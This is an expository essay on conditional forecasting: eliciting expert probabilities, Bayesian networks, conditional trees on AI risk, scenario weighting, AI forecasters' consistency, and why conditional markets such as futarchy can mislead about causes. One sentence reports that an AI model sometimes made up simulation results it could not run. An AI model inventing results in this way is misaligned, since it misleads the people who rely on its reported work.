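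Even without this confusion, people's answers depend on whether the condition is the cause or the effect. In a 1980 study, Tversky and Kahneman asked whether it is more likely that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. 75 people correctly said the probabilities are equal, but 69 chose the girl and only 21 chose the mother. People also overestimate how strongly a condition predicts an outcome. If height and weight have a correlation of 0.5, the best guess for a man one standard deviation above average weight is that he is half a standard deviation above average height, but most people guess nearly a full standard deviation. An expert who makes the same error will put P(B|A) and P(B|not A) too far apart, which makes the indicator look more useful than it is.

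Wording is the easiest thing for a planner to fix. Some people hear "what is the chance of a bad report and a replacement?" as "what is the chance of a replacement after a bad report?", and answer 60% instead of 18%. Asking "out of 100 futures like this one, how many have both?" makes this misreading less likely.

### Networks of linked events

Most outcomes depend on more than one earlier event, and a table of every combination quickly becomes too large for an expert to fill in. A Bayesian network reduces the work. The planner draws an arrow from each event to those it directly influences, and asks the expert only for the probability of each event given the events pointing to it. If no event has more than two arrows pointing to it, ten yes-or-no events need at most 35 probabilities instead of a table with 1,024 entries.

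Add C to the barrier example, for "a new barrier is working by 2060". The arrows run from the report to the approval and from the approval to the barrier. Suppose the expert gives C a 70% chance if ministers approve a replacement by 2035 and 5% if they do not. Then

P(C|A) = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 44%

P(C|not A) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 18%

The planner now knows how well a bad report in 2030 predicts the state of the defences 30 years later, without asking anyone that question directly.

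The network needs fewer probabilities because the planner leaves out some arrows. Leaving out the arrow from the report to the new barrier means assuming that the report no longer affects the chance of a barrier once we know what ministers decided. That may be wrong, because a frightening report could also speed up construction. If an approval that follows a bad report leads to a working barrier 85% of the time instead of 70%, P(C|A) rises from 44% to 53%. So the planner should ask experts about the missing arrows as well as the numbers.

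Building the network from things experts can observe also helps. Werner and colleagues report that nuclear-safety experts refused to estimate a model's abstract coefficients, so researchers asked them about observable results and inferred the coefficients from their answers.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to decide when an AI model adds too much risk of cyberattacks. It criticizes many AI companies' thresholds for depending entirely on test scores or narrow scenarios and having little evidence behind them. In a network, test results would be one input among several, and the links would show how a better score leads to more harm. The paper illustrates this with phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, but does not propose a definitive threshold.

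A network of this kind would have let each side in the dispute over Anthropic's thresholds point to the link it doubted. It would not have settled the dispute, since nobody has good data on how test scores relate to actual harm.

### Conditional trees

To build a network, the planner must already know which events belong in it. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such events systematically by using conditional trees. These are simplified Bayesian networks that start with one distant outcome and work back to nearer events that would change its probability. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) used AI causing human extinction by 2100 as the outcome.

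Researchers interviewed 21 specialists in AI or related risks and three "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of accurate forecasting. In about an hour, each person estimated the chance of extinction and named events that were at least 10% likely and would change the estimate considerably, usually one each for 2030, 2050 and 2070. The person then gave a new estimate, supposing that the event had happened. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive a $1,000 prize.

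The researchers turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions with definite answers. For example, one specialist's worry that AI might shut people out of public life became a question about whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would do at least one of several things, such as freezing the assets of 1% of the population for over a year or keeping 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. They adjusted the figures when an event looked almost certain or almost impossible, because forecasters would learn little from the answer.

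Answering 75 such questions properly would take days, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each. Five colleagues of the researchers stood in for the worried experts and also ranked the questions. The researchers picked the questions that scored well with either group, some on which the groups disagreed, and two at random from the bottom half as a check. The same eight superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each chosen question.

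For every question, the forecasters gave the probability of the event, P(C), and the probability of extinction if it happened, P(U|C). The formula for P(B) above then gives the probability of extinction if the event doesn't happen. The survey software also asked forecasters to revise incoherent answers. For example, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average. Someone with that estimate can't also say that an event has a 10% chance and would raise the risk to 3%, because those two answers alone imply a chance of extinction of at least 0.3%.

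The value of a question is the amount its answer would change the forecast, averaged over the possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Here D measures the size of a change from an old probability p to a new one q. McCaslin and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

They then divide the result by the most that any question could score, which is the value of learning the outcome itself:

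−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This gives the share of the uncertainty that the question should remove on average. In the barrier example, the engineers' report would remove about 12% of the uncertainty over whether ministers approve a replacement. An event with a 1% chance of happening that would make approval 95% likely would change the forecast far more than the report if it happened. But it would remove only 1.5% of the uncertainty on average, because it will probably never happen.

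McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most users on two forecasting websites, under some restrictions. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as valuable (p = .025). Their questions due after that were on average eleven times as valuable, but that difference was not statistically significant.

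The best of their questions, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective, removed 6.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty. The best website question removed 0.28%.

The test was small, and the eight people who rated the questions all thought extinction very unlikely. They had helped choose most of the questions, which gave those questions an advantage. The popular questions also had a different purpose, because people often forecast events that matter in themselves. A single strong opinion could decide a ranking, and one very high rating helped the question about AI shutting people out of public life come top among those due by 2030. For every question, at least one person would have learned almost nothing from the answer.

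The quick first round was also unreliable. It eliminated the question about large-scale deaths, which ranked first after the researchers brought it back for a later survey. Among the worried experts, a question drawn at random from the bottom half ranked second of those due by 2030. Only four to six experts rated each question, so their rankings are even less certain than the superforecasters'.

More fundamentally, the measure shows how much people expect to change their minds, not whether they would be right to. The first answers arrive in 2030. The wording of the condition may also reverse the direction of the change. The experts thought extinction nearly twice as likely if AI shut people out of public life. In another of the institute's studies, a worried group that overlapped heavily with these experts said its estimate would fall if a series of AI incidents killed many people or did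 great damage, mostly because such events might frighten society into acting. An institute researcher suggested that the difference might come from the wording or just from the small number of respondents.

I still expect the interviews to be worth copying, because most organisations choose their indicators without any comparison. McCaslin and colleagues recommend holding shorter interviews and taking only one or two questions from each.

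### Attaching weights to scenarios

Central banks have the opposite problem of many conditions without probabilities. Staff at the US Federal Reserve describe what would happen to the economy in a credit crunch or a housing slump, but not how likely these events are. Their separate statistical forecasts give a probability for each rate of growth but don't identify what would cause it.

*Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for connecting scenarios to a statistical forecast, called the reference. The method turns each scenario into a probability distribution over outcomes, mixes these distributions, and adjusts the weight of each scenario until the mixture is as close as possible to the reference. Domenico Giannone presented it in 2025 at a forum described in the Bank of England's *The inaugural Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy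 Forum* (2025).

In effect, this reverses the coherence check by calculating the weights from a trusted overall forecast, so the weights are only as good as that forecast. In the barrier example, the chance of approval is 60% after a bad report and 20% otherwise. If the trusted forecast of approval is 32%, the weight on a bad report must be 30%. If it is 50%, the weight must be 75%.

Adrian and colleagues measure how closely the mixture matches the reference by imagining that they draw an outcome from one of the two, chosen with equal probability, and guess which it came from. A higher expected error rate means a closer match, and a rate of 0.5 means the two are identical.

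They can also add an artificial "backstop" scenario with a very wide range of outcomes. If the backstop gets a lot of weight, the staff's scenarios leave out some risk that the reference includes.

Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, applied the method to the scenarios that Federal Reserve staff wrote in December 2007, just before the financial crisis. They used two references from the time. New York Fed staff, who were in daily contact with Wall Street, had in effect put the chance of a shrinking economy at 25%, while a survey of professional forecasters implied only 7%.

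| Scenario | Growth forecast for 2008 | Weight, New York Fed reference | Weight, survey reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's main forecast | 1.3% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Credit crunch | −0.4% | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Greater housing correction | 0.9% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Stronger domestic demand | 1.7% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| More room to grow | 1.9% | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Greater cost pressure | 1.2% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Interest rates as markets expect | 1.6% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

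The same credit crunch scenario gets about 18 times as much weight with one reference as with the other. The 0.24 also results partly from the method's rule that no scenario can outweigh the main forecast.

The Bank of England describes the method as a way to quantify how likely the scenarios are, but the 2026 paper cautions that the weights are generally not probabilities that the scenarios will happen. For example, housing was a serious danger, but the housing scenario got almost no weight because its growth forecast was too close to the main one to improve the match. The weights equal true probabilities only if the scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping and all the forecasts, including the reference, come from the same model. A planner should therefore not put the 0.24 into the cost-loss formula.

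The method is better at showing what the scenarios leave out. Even with the best weights, they matched the lower end of the New York Fed's forecast poorly because none was severe enough. The Bank of England says the method would have pointed the Fed's staff towards a more extreme scenario before the crisis. The Bank's example depends on a kind of forecasting model that did not exist in 2007, but the New York Fed's own forecast, which was available at the time, led to the same conclusion.

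### AI forecasters

An AI system can produce conditional forecasts in minutes, which makes it practical to ask about dozens of conditions. *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes one such system from FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts. The user states an outcome and a condition, and the system forecasts the outcome with and without the condition in a single run and gives one explanation for both forecasts.

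Running the two branches together matters because AI answers vary from run to run. If each separate forecast typically varies by five points, the difference between the two varies by about seven, which could hide a real effect or create the appearance of one. FutureSearch advises that if both branches come out nearly the same, the condition probably doesn't matter to the outcome. It directs users to a different tool when the condition is their own choice, since that is a question about causes. The company gives no evidence that joint runs are more accurate.

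There is better evidence that they are more consistent. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three AI models for probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring above 90% or above 95% with reviewers. They counted an answer as a failure if someone could bet against it and be certain to win. For example, if a model gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative, a pair of bets that pay $1 on each outcome would cost $1.10 at those probabilities and return exactly $1.

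When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule produced failures more than half the time. When they asked the questions in the same chat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 3 of 30 cases and its smaller Gemma 4 in one. The models could evidently follow the rules when they could see their earlier answers. But if a model's first answer is bad and it fits its later answers to that one, they will be consistent with each other and still wrong.

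*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on the same check as in the barrier example, whether P(B) equals the weighted average of P(B | A) and P(B | not A). The models were asked each question separately. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed on 45% to 47% of the sets of questions. An error counted as a failure only if it was at least as bad as giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 110%.

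They also tested whether consistent models forecast better, because a planner could then judge a forecaster on questions about 2050 without waiting for the outcomes. How badly models failed one check, that P(A) × P(B|A) equals P(A and B), correlated strongly with their forecasting errors (0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another). For the check from the barrier example, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11. Making a model more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks.

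The best-known comparisons of AI and human forecasters on ordinary questions date from 2024. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists results from a benchmark that uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. Zero is perfect, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.096, the general public 0.121, and the leading AI models between 0.122 and 0.136. Another 2024 study found that averaging the forecasts of 12 models did about as well as a crowd of 925 people. AI models have improved greatly since then, so these early scores don't show how they compare with people now.

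None of these scores measures accuracy on conditional questions, which are harder to grade because at most one of the two branches happens. An AI forecaster could match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions and still misjudge how much a condition matters.

AI models are more reliable when someone else supplies the probabilities. Filbry and colleagues gave models invented scientific problems with every probability stated, and had them revise their beliefs as results came in. Models did badly when they answered immediately, but were nearly exact on the simpler problems when they could reason first. On problems too complicated to solve by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed a simulation, but sometimes made up the results when it couldn't run one. When it could run code, its answers closely matched the correct ones.

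For now, a planner can trust a good model that can run code to do the calculations in a large Bayesian network, and should spend the time saved on the input probabilities. If the model also supplies those probabilities, it is sensible to ask for P(A), P(B|A), P(B|not A) and P(B) in one chat, and to repeat this in several new chats. The answers within each chat should be consistent, and the spread between chats gives a rough idea of how far to trust them.

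## Why a conditional forecast does not show what a decision will cause

A set of conditional forecasts can be consistent and still mislead the person who asked for them, if the condition is that person's own decision. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an example. The company asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 about an imaginary policymaker's choice of whether to back a law pausing the training of the most advanced AI systems. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI-caused event doing more than a billion dollars of damage if the United States passed such a law before the end of 2026, and an 8% chance if it did not.

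The model put the chance of a pause at only 1.5%, because neither the president nor Congress wanted one, and reasoned that they would change their minds only if something had frightened them badly. A world with a pause was "overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock", and a world that has had such a shock is dangerous. This is why the model forecast that a disaster was about eight times as likely with a pause, but most readers would conclude that the pause itself causes the increase.

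This is a sensible conditional forecast, but it does not show how Congress should vote, because voting for a pause does not cause the shock.

### A pause that helps but looks dangerous

A small model with invented numbers produces much the same pattern. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a shock. Congress passes a pause in half of the futures with a shock and in 0.5% of the others. Without a pause, the chance of disaster is 80% after a shock and 7% otherwise, and a pause cuts either figure by a quarter. In 10,000 futures we would expect:

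| | Futures | Futures with a pause | Chance of disaster with a pause | Chance of disaster without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 200 | 100 | 60% | 80% |
| No shock | 9,800 | 49 | 5.25% | 7% |

Congress passes a pause in 149 futures, and 100 of those follow a shock. Disaster happens in about 63 of the 149, or 42%. Only 100 of the other 9,851 futures have a shock, and disaster happens in about 8% of the 9,851. A forecaster who knows all these numbers should therefore put the chance of disaster at 42% if Congress passes a pause and 8% if it doesn't.

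Now suppose the policymaker could choose whether to pause in every future. There would be about 635 disasters (6.3%) if it paused in all 10,000 futures and 846 (8.5%) if it paused in none. Pausing would prevent about a quarter of disasters, even though the conditional forecasts make it look five times as dangerous as not pausing.

Statisticians write the number the policymaker needs as P(B|do(A)), the probability of B if someone brings A about. In the model it is

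P(disaster | do(pause)) = 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 5.25% = 6.3%

The conditional forecast averages the same two risks, 60% after a shock and 5.25% without one, but gives the 60% a weight of 67% instead of 2%, because 67% of pauses follow a shock. If the pause had no effect, this forecast would be 56%. The pause would have to prevent 86% of disasters before the forecast given a pause was lower than the forecast given no pause.

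In the model, a pause is 100 times as likely after a shock as without one, but a ratio of about three is enough to make the forecasts wrong about the direction of the pause's effect. Many laws are at least three times as likely to pass after a crisis.

Sometimes the outcome causes the decision. In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the blogger Dynomight imagines a climate treaty that does nothing, which countries sign only because rising emissions have alarmed voters. Emissions will then be higher in futures with the treaty. A decision can also reveal something about the people who make it. Dynomight cites a 2022 market, run with internet points, that implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and 5.4% if it did not. Dynomight is probably right that fear of escalation explains the gap, but a declaration would also suggest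 that NATO's leaders were willing to take other risks.

### Letting markets choose policies

Markets, like experts, can produce these forecasts. In a conditional market on the pause, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a disaster happens, and the market returns everyone's money if Congress passes no pause. In the model, a contract is worth 42 cents, because buyers can win or lose money only if there is a pause. Contracts in a second market, which returns everyone's money if there is a pause, would trade at about 8 cents.

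In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such pairs of prices to advise decisions, and he soon called the use of this idea in government futarchy. Weidener and Shilina, in *Futarchy in decentralized science* (2025), summarize it as "vote on values but bet on beliefs". Citizens vote on a measure of success, such as national income, and the government adopts whichever policy has the higher conditional price. Hanson's slides *Conditional Markets* use the example of deciding whether to move troops. Traders price the chance of war if the troops move and if they stay, and the decision-maker compares the two.

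People can profit by trading on what they know, but even if traders know all the causes, conditional prices may not show what a decision will cause. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), by Anders_H, describes seven equally likely futures in which everyone knows that the choice of US president has no effect on whether North Korea attacks. Choosing either candidate would leave the chance of an attack at 2/7. But the North Korean leader's survival affects both the election and the attack, so Hillary Clinton wins in three of the futures, one with an attack, and Jeb Bush wins in four, also one with an attack. The price of a contract on an attack is therefore 33 cents conditional on Clinton winning and 25 cents conditional on Bush winning. A country that followed these prices would elect Bush to reduce the risk of an attack, even though electing him would not reduce it.

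### Dynomight's coins

In 2025 Dynomight constructed a case in which these distortions remain even when the market price alone settles the decision. It is a counterexample to an argument that a supporter of futarchy might make, that the distortions come from outside the market and so should disappear under such a rule.

Coin A has a 60% chance of heads on each flip. Coin B gives the same result every time, and there is a 59% chance that this result is heads and a 41% chance that it is tails. Each coin has its own market, where traders buy contracts on heads. When trading closes, the organiser flips the coin whose contracts cost more. Those contracts pay $1 if the coin lands heads, and the organiser refunds all bets on the other coin. Anyone who wants heads and has to choose now should choose A.

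Suppose, though, that the organiser will reveal B's type 24 hours before trading closes. If B always lands heads, its price will rise to nearly $1, and the organiser will flip it and pay its holders. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and its holders will get their money back. Buyers of B can hardly lose, so a contract is worth almost $1 from the start. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a newsletter from the play-money forecasting site Manifold, reports that B's price rose to 90% when a user ran this experiment.

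Once the organiser has revealed the type, the prices are right, so a decision made at the close is a good one. Dynomight therefore added a version in which nobody knows when the close will come. Every day there is a 1 in 30 chance that trading ends immediately and an equal chance that the organiser reveals B's type. The close is thus as likely to come before the news as after it. The fair price U of a B contract satisfies

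U = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41 × U)

The first term covers an early close, when the organiser flips B without anyone knowing its type. The second covers the case where the news comes first, and holders either win $1 or get U back. The answer is 74 cents, so the market picks B over A.

That mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. With a 45% chance that B always lands heads, the same calculation gives 62 cents, still above A's 60. If trading then closes before the news, following the market lowers the chance of heads from 60% to 45%.

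Dynomight also argued that no change to the payments can solve the problem, as long as the market cancels all bets on a policy whose price ends too low. Two traders might agree that a policy has an even chance of going ahead, and that it would succeed 70% of the time in the cases where it does. In the cases where it does not, one thinks it would have succeeded 50% of the time and the other 10%, so their overall estimates of its success are 60% and 40%. But both get their money back in those cases, whether or not the policy would have succeeded. Every payment rule therefore gives them the same expected profit at every price, so they bid the same amount and the price cannot reflect the difference between their estimates.

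The argument is correct, but it assumes that a low-priced policy is never carried out, and that traders' overall estimates differ from their estimates for the futures in which the policy goes ahead. A designer can try to change either condition. The second holds only if traders will learn something about the policy from the final price that they don't know when they bid.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson knew about this problem from the beginning and calls it decision selection bias. It arises when information appears after traders set a price and someone then uses that information to decide. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), he accepts that both coin markets give badly biased prices and that relying on them would be a mistake. He proposes preventing news from arriving between the price and the decision. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organiser can hold a market just before each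 possible moment, with "wait" as a third option. B then trades at its true value of 59 cents.

Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example in which a company's board knows exactly what the shares would be worth with and without the chief executive, while traders know only roughly. The board makes the better choice, so the price conditional on keeping the chief executive reflects only cases where keeping is better, and the price conditional on dismissal reflects only cases where dismissal is better. Hanson chose numbers for which the price is higher for keeping the chief executive even though, on the traders' information, the company should dismiss them. He then tried many other relationships between the two values and concluded that such reversals are rare.

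He advises basing the decision on the price, or having the decision-makers trade so that the price reflects what they know. The decision should also come at a clearly announced time, with extra rewards for information just before it.

In the pause model this works if a shock is public. After a shock, traders compare 60% with 80%, and otherwise they compare 5.25% with 7%. Both comparisons favour the pause by the right amount. But if lawmakers have seen a secret report of a shock and traders have not, the prices go back to 42 and 8 cents. Letting the lawmakers trade would correct the prices, if they are willing to trade on secret information and the law allows it.

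Hanson's *Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances* (2025) adds that traders who use the most accurate kind of probability will outcompete the others, and that decision-makers should want the same kind. In the secret report example, this argument gives the wrong result. A trader who reasons that a pause lowers the risk to 6.3% and sells contracts at that price loses an average of 36 cents on each one that counts. The traders who do well price contracts at 42 cents, because they correctly infer that a pause means a shock. Hanson's argument holds when traders know at least as much as the people deciding, and he says that the bias can return when traders know less.

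Hanson's conditions are realistic for a board that votes on a set date using published accounts. They are much less realistic for a legislature that reacts to events over several months and receives intelligence briefings that traders never see.

### Can a market mislead itself?

In January 2026 another critic argued that a market can distort its own prices even when it fully controls the decision. The critic's example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. Traders might believe that the market would approve the bull only when the economy is strong. Contracts that count only if the bull goes ahead would then mostly count in a strong economy, so traders would pay more for them.

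Suppose good and bad times are equally likely. The country scores 100 on the chosen measure of welfare in good times and 60 in bad times, and the bull lowers either score by 2. If the market approves the bull in 70% of good times and 30% of bad times, the average score is 86 when it approves and 72 when it rejects. The average is 14 points higher with the bull, even though the bull always lowers the score by 2.

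The result depends on the 70% and 30% figures, which the critic's model assumes. If all the traders have the same information, they cannot learn anything new about the economy from the market's choice, so the true averages are 80 without the bull and 78 with it. A trader who sees the no-bull contract at 72 can buy it until its price rises above 78. This stops the bull and makes a profit, so the belief should not last.

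It could survive if traders have different private information, because a rising no-bull price might then mean that others have had bad news. Traders may also benefit from sharing the belief. Someone with bad news about the economy can put all their money into the market that the news makes more likely to count, instead of tying up half of it in one that will be cancelled. The critic points out that markets are most useful when information is scattered, which is also when this bias is worst.

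This is a good reason to doubt that putting the market in charge is enough, but it does not show how large the bias would be. The critic's field evidence comes from an internal market at Ford in the mid-2000s, where cheap and middling ideas for car features were overpriced. Traders may have assumed that management would test only promising ideas. But managers chose what to test, so the Ford case is better evidence for the older problem of decision-makers knowing more than traders.

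### Deciding some cases by lot

The most reliable remedy is to make some decisions at random, as medical researchers do in trials. A random choice gives no information about the world, so a forecast conditional on it is also a forecast of what the decision will cause. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, the market returns all bets and the decision-maker chooses freely, with the option of using the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets count and a coin toss settles the decision.

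Bets should count only when the decision is made at random. Suppose Congress decides on the pause by coin toss 5% of the time and as usual otherwise. If all bets count, the conditional forecasts are 19% with a pause and 8% without, which is still the wrong way round. If bets count only when the decision is made by coin toss, the forecasts are 6.3% with a pause and 8.5% without, which are the numbers the policymaker wants.

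Hanson thinks it would do less harm to randomly reject 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise have accepted, since skipping a good change usually does less harm than adopting a bad one. A reader of the post asked whether the bets would also have to depend on the rejection being random. In the pause model they would, because otherwise the forecast without a pause stays at 8%. If only random rejections count, that forecast rises to 56%, because two thirds of them follow a shock. The forecast with a pause is 42%, so the comparison correctly shows that a pause lowers the probability by a quarter. But the random rejections would mostly stop pauses that the country needed, and the no-pause bets would count in only about one future in 1,300.

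Bets that rarely stand also attract few traders. Suppose someone finds a contract priced at 40 cents that is really worth 50. Buying $100 worth would earn $25 on average if the bets stood. With a 1 in 20 chance of that, the expected profit is $1.25, while $100 in a savings account paying 4% would earn $4 in a year. Manipulation also becomes cheap. The January 2026 critic describes a contractor who bids up the price of its own proposal when bets stand 1% of the time and officials usually follow the price anyway. The contractor would very probably get its money back and might well win the work.

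Theorists have found that forecasters are rewarded for honesty only if every option has some chance of being chosen. This means sometimes choosing an option that forecasters consider worse, which *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) looks for ways to avoid. Such choices are tolerable when the decisions are small and numerous. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) used a market to choose which of 41 published social science experiments to repeat. Their 162 traders, each given tokens worth $50, knew that the researchers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two picked at random from the other 17. The researchers scaled up payments on the random picks to make up for their small chance of selection.

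When repeated, ten of the 12 high-priced studies gave a significant result in the same direction as the original, compared with four of the 12 low-priced ones. The prices were therefore informative even though they determined which studies the researchers repeated. This case is easier than most policies because repeating a study does not change whether its finding is true, and nobody is harmed by a poor random pick.

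Some decisions are already nearly random. Hanson has suggested election markets that count only if the vote is very close, because small accidents then determine the winner. Dynomight cautions that a narrow result may have effects of its own. If one candidate's supporters would riot after a narrow defeat, the market would make electing the opponent look more dangerous than it would be after a clear win.

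### Better questions instead of random decisions

Planners can't reasonably randomize a decision as large as whether NATO imposes a no-fly zone, so they have to improve the question instead. One way is to state the reason for the decision. If the condition is only "if Congress passes a pause", forecasters have to guess why it did. Adding "and no serious AI incident has happened first" rules out the most likely explanation, and in the model the answers become 5.25% and 7%. The question must then define a serious incident, and if a pause is unlikely without one, the condition will probably never be met.

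A planner can also ask for forecasts both with and without an incident, and weight them by the current chance of each case. That gives the 6.3% and 8.5% from the formula above. But the number of forecasts doubles with each additional yes-or-no common cause. With ten such causes, a choice between two options would require 2,048 forecasts, and in a market nearly all of those bets would be refunded. Anders_H adds that people may disagree about which causes matter. The list must also leave out anything the decision changes. For example, if a pause would drive AI companies abroad, asking separately about futures where they leave and where they stay would hide part of the pause's effect.

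If the outcome is measured after the decision, it can't have caused the decision. For example, a market can forecast a company's share price in two years if the company dismisses its chief executive next month. A fall in the price after the dismissal can't be the reason for it. But the two could still share a cause, as in Dynomight's example of a new owner who hates the chief executive enough to fire them and then wreck the company.

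When decision-makers know more than forecasters, the simplest course is for them to share what they know. FutureSearch requires this for its "decision forecasts", which it offers to people who want forecasts conditional on their own choices. A specific person must be making the decision, supply the relevant background, decide soon, and find the decision hard to reverse. The company then tells its AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with that person and to forecast each option as a separate hypothetical.

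The instructions also tell the forecaster to include other people's reactions, such as a public grant attracting further donors. A user planning an anonymous gift can say so and get a different answer, because a grant's effect depends on details such as whether it is public.

The requirements suit a foundation deciding on an application, but not the pause, since Congress has 535 voting members and can repeal a law. FutureSearch admits that it did not fix its own opening example. FutureSearch also sells the tool, and the track record it cites is the underlying forecaster's. Its evidence for the causal part is mostly that the forecaster's reasoning looks like a good human adviser's.

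Simulations allow a stricter test, because researchers can run the same world with and without a change. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to forecast infections in a simulated epidemic if some of the population received a vaccine on day 21. They compared the answers with 1,000 runs of each case. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. In forecasts without the vaccine, though, only seven of 24 models beat a textbook set of epidemic equations.

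The researchers also tested ordinary conditional forecasts in a strategy game, by revealing one true fact about what happened later and asking the same question again. When the fact mattered, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount, and on average they were no more accurate than before. The models ran on their lowest reasoning settings, so they might do better with more reasoning. The vaccine test was also easier in one respect than advising a policymaker, because the vaccine simply appeared and a model had no reason to infer anything about the epidemic from its arrival.

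### What happened when organisations tried it

Optimism, which runs a group of linked blockchain networks, held one of the largest live trials in 2025. It wanted to raise the value of the assets people deposit on its networks, and 22 projects competed for grants of 100,000 of its tokens. Forecasters traded on how much each project would add to that value over 84 days, and the five projects with the highest forecasts won grants. Optimism's existing grants council separately chose five from the same list.

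According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 people took part, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots. The market and the council chose two of the same projects. The market's choices added about $32.5 million more than the council's, but most of the difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The market picked the two best performers and the worst. Its top choice, Rocket Pool, which the council had ranked second, added nothing.

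The forecasts were far too high. For the five winners they totaled about $239 million, while a forum member who commented on the results put the actual gain at about $31 million. Traders used play money, so they lost no real money by inflating a forecast, and anyone connected with a project had a reason to push its price up.

A deeper problem was that traders estimated each project's growth if it received a grant, but not its growth without one. A project that was going to grow anyway would score well even if the grant did nothing for it. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* suggests that this matters. Projects that won grants through the market seemed to grow faster afterwards, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysts allowed for each project's earlier growth. With only five winners and 17 other projects, they could not rule out a real benefit.

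The Uniswap Foundation, which funds projects around a cryptocurrency exchange, used a better method in July 2025. Traders priced the deposits of four lending services both with and without a $100,000 grant, and the service with the biggest gap won the grant. Geer (2025), in *Piloting Conditional Funding Markets for Unichain Growth*, reports that the winner, Morpho, then averaged $207 million in deposits over 30 days, 11.8% more than expected. The foundation counts the pilot as a success, but a good result with the grant is little evidence of what Morpho would have achieved without it, which nobody observed.

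This market used real money but had only 29 forecasters and about $70,000 of trading. A team that hoped to win $100,000 could have afforded to lose a fair amount of money to move the price. Geer says insiders had more influence than the foundation expected. Their trades might have made the prices more accurate, as Hanson would hope, or just favoured their own projects, and the result does not show which.

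Other tests are less informative. Manifold users beat a single opponent 4–3 at rock paper scissors by letting a conditional market choose their moves, but players choosing at random would win such a match half the time. Weidener and Shilina found that futarchy would have led to the same decision as a science-funding group in every past case they examined. But they ran no market, and they assigned the expected outcomes themselves when they already knew what the group had decided.

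The projects ranked fifth and sixth had nearly identical forecasts, about $41.2 million each, but only one received a grant. Optimism could have chosen between them by coin toss with almost no loss in forecast value. Repeating this over many rounds would show whether the grants make any difference to projects near the cutoff, although not to those at the top of the list.

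## Scoring forecasts whose condition may never occur

The AI model forecast a 62% chance of disaster if the United States paused AI training, but only a 1.5% chance of a pause by the end of 2026. If no pause happens by then, the 62% forecast can't be scored. Many forecasts behind conditional policies can't be scored for the same reason, especially those about rare and dangerous conditions, and planners still have to decide which forecasters to trust.

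### Called-off bets

In the 1930s the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed treating a probability as a price. Someone who thinks an event has a 60% chance should be willing to pay up to 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens. A conditional probability is then the price of a contract that is refunded if the condition does not occur, as in a conditional market.

In the Thames example, an expert estimated a 60% chance that ministers would approve a new barrier if engineers reported bad wear. The matching called-off contract costs 60 cents. If engineers report bad wear, it pays $1 when ministers approve the barrier and nothing when they refuse. If engineers don't report bad wear, the buyer gets the 60 cents back.

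The expert's other forecasts fix this price, because a buyer can assemble the same payments from two ordinary contracts. One pays $1 if there is both a bad report and an approval, which has an 18% chance, so it is worth 18 cents. The other pays 60 cents if there is no bad report, which has a 70% chance, so it is worth 42 cents. Together they cost 60 cents. An expert who offered 70 cents for the called-off contract would be overpaying, since the matching pair would cost 18 + 49 = 67 cents. A trader could sell the expert the contract, buy the pair from the same expert and keep three cents whatever happened. If q is the price, then

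q = P(A and B) + q × P(not A)

which rearranges to q = P(A and B)/P(A), the usual definition of P(B|A).

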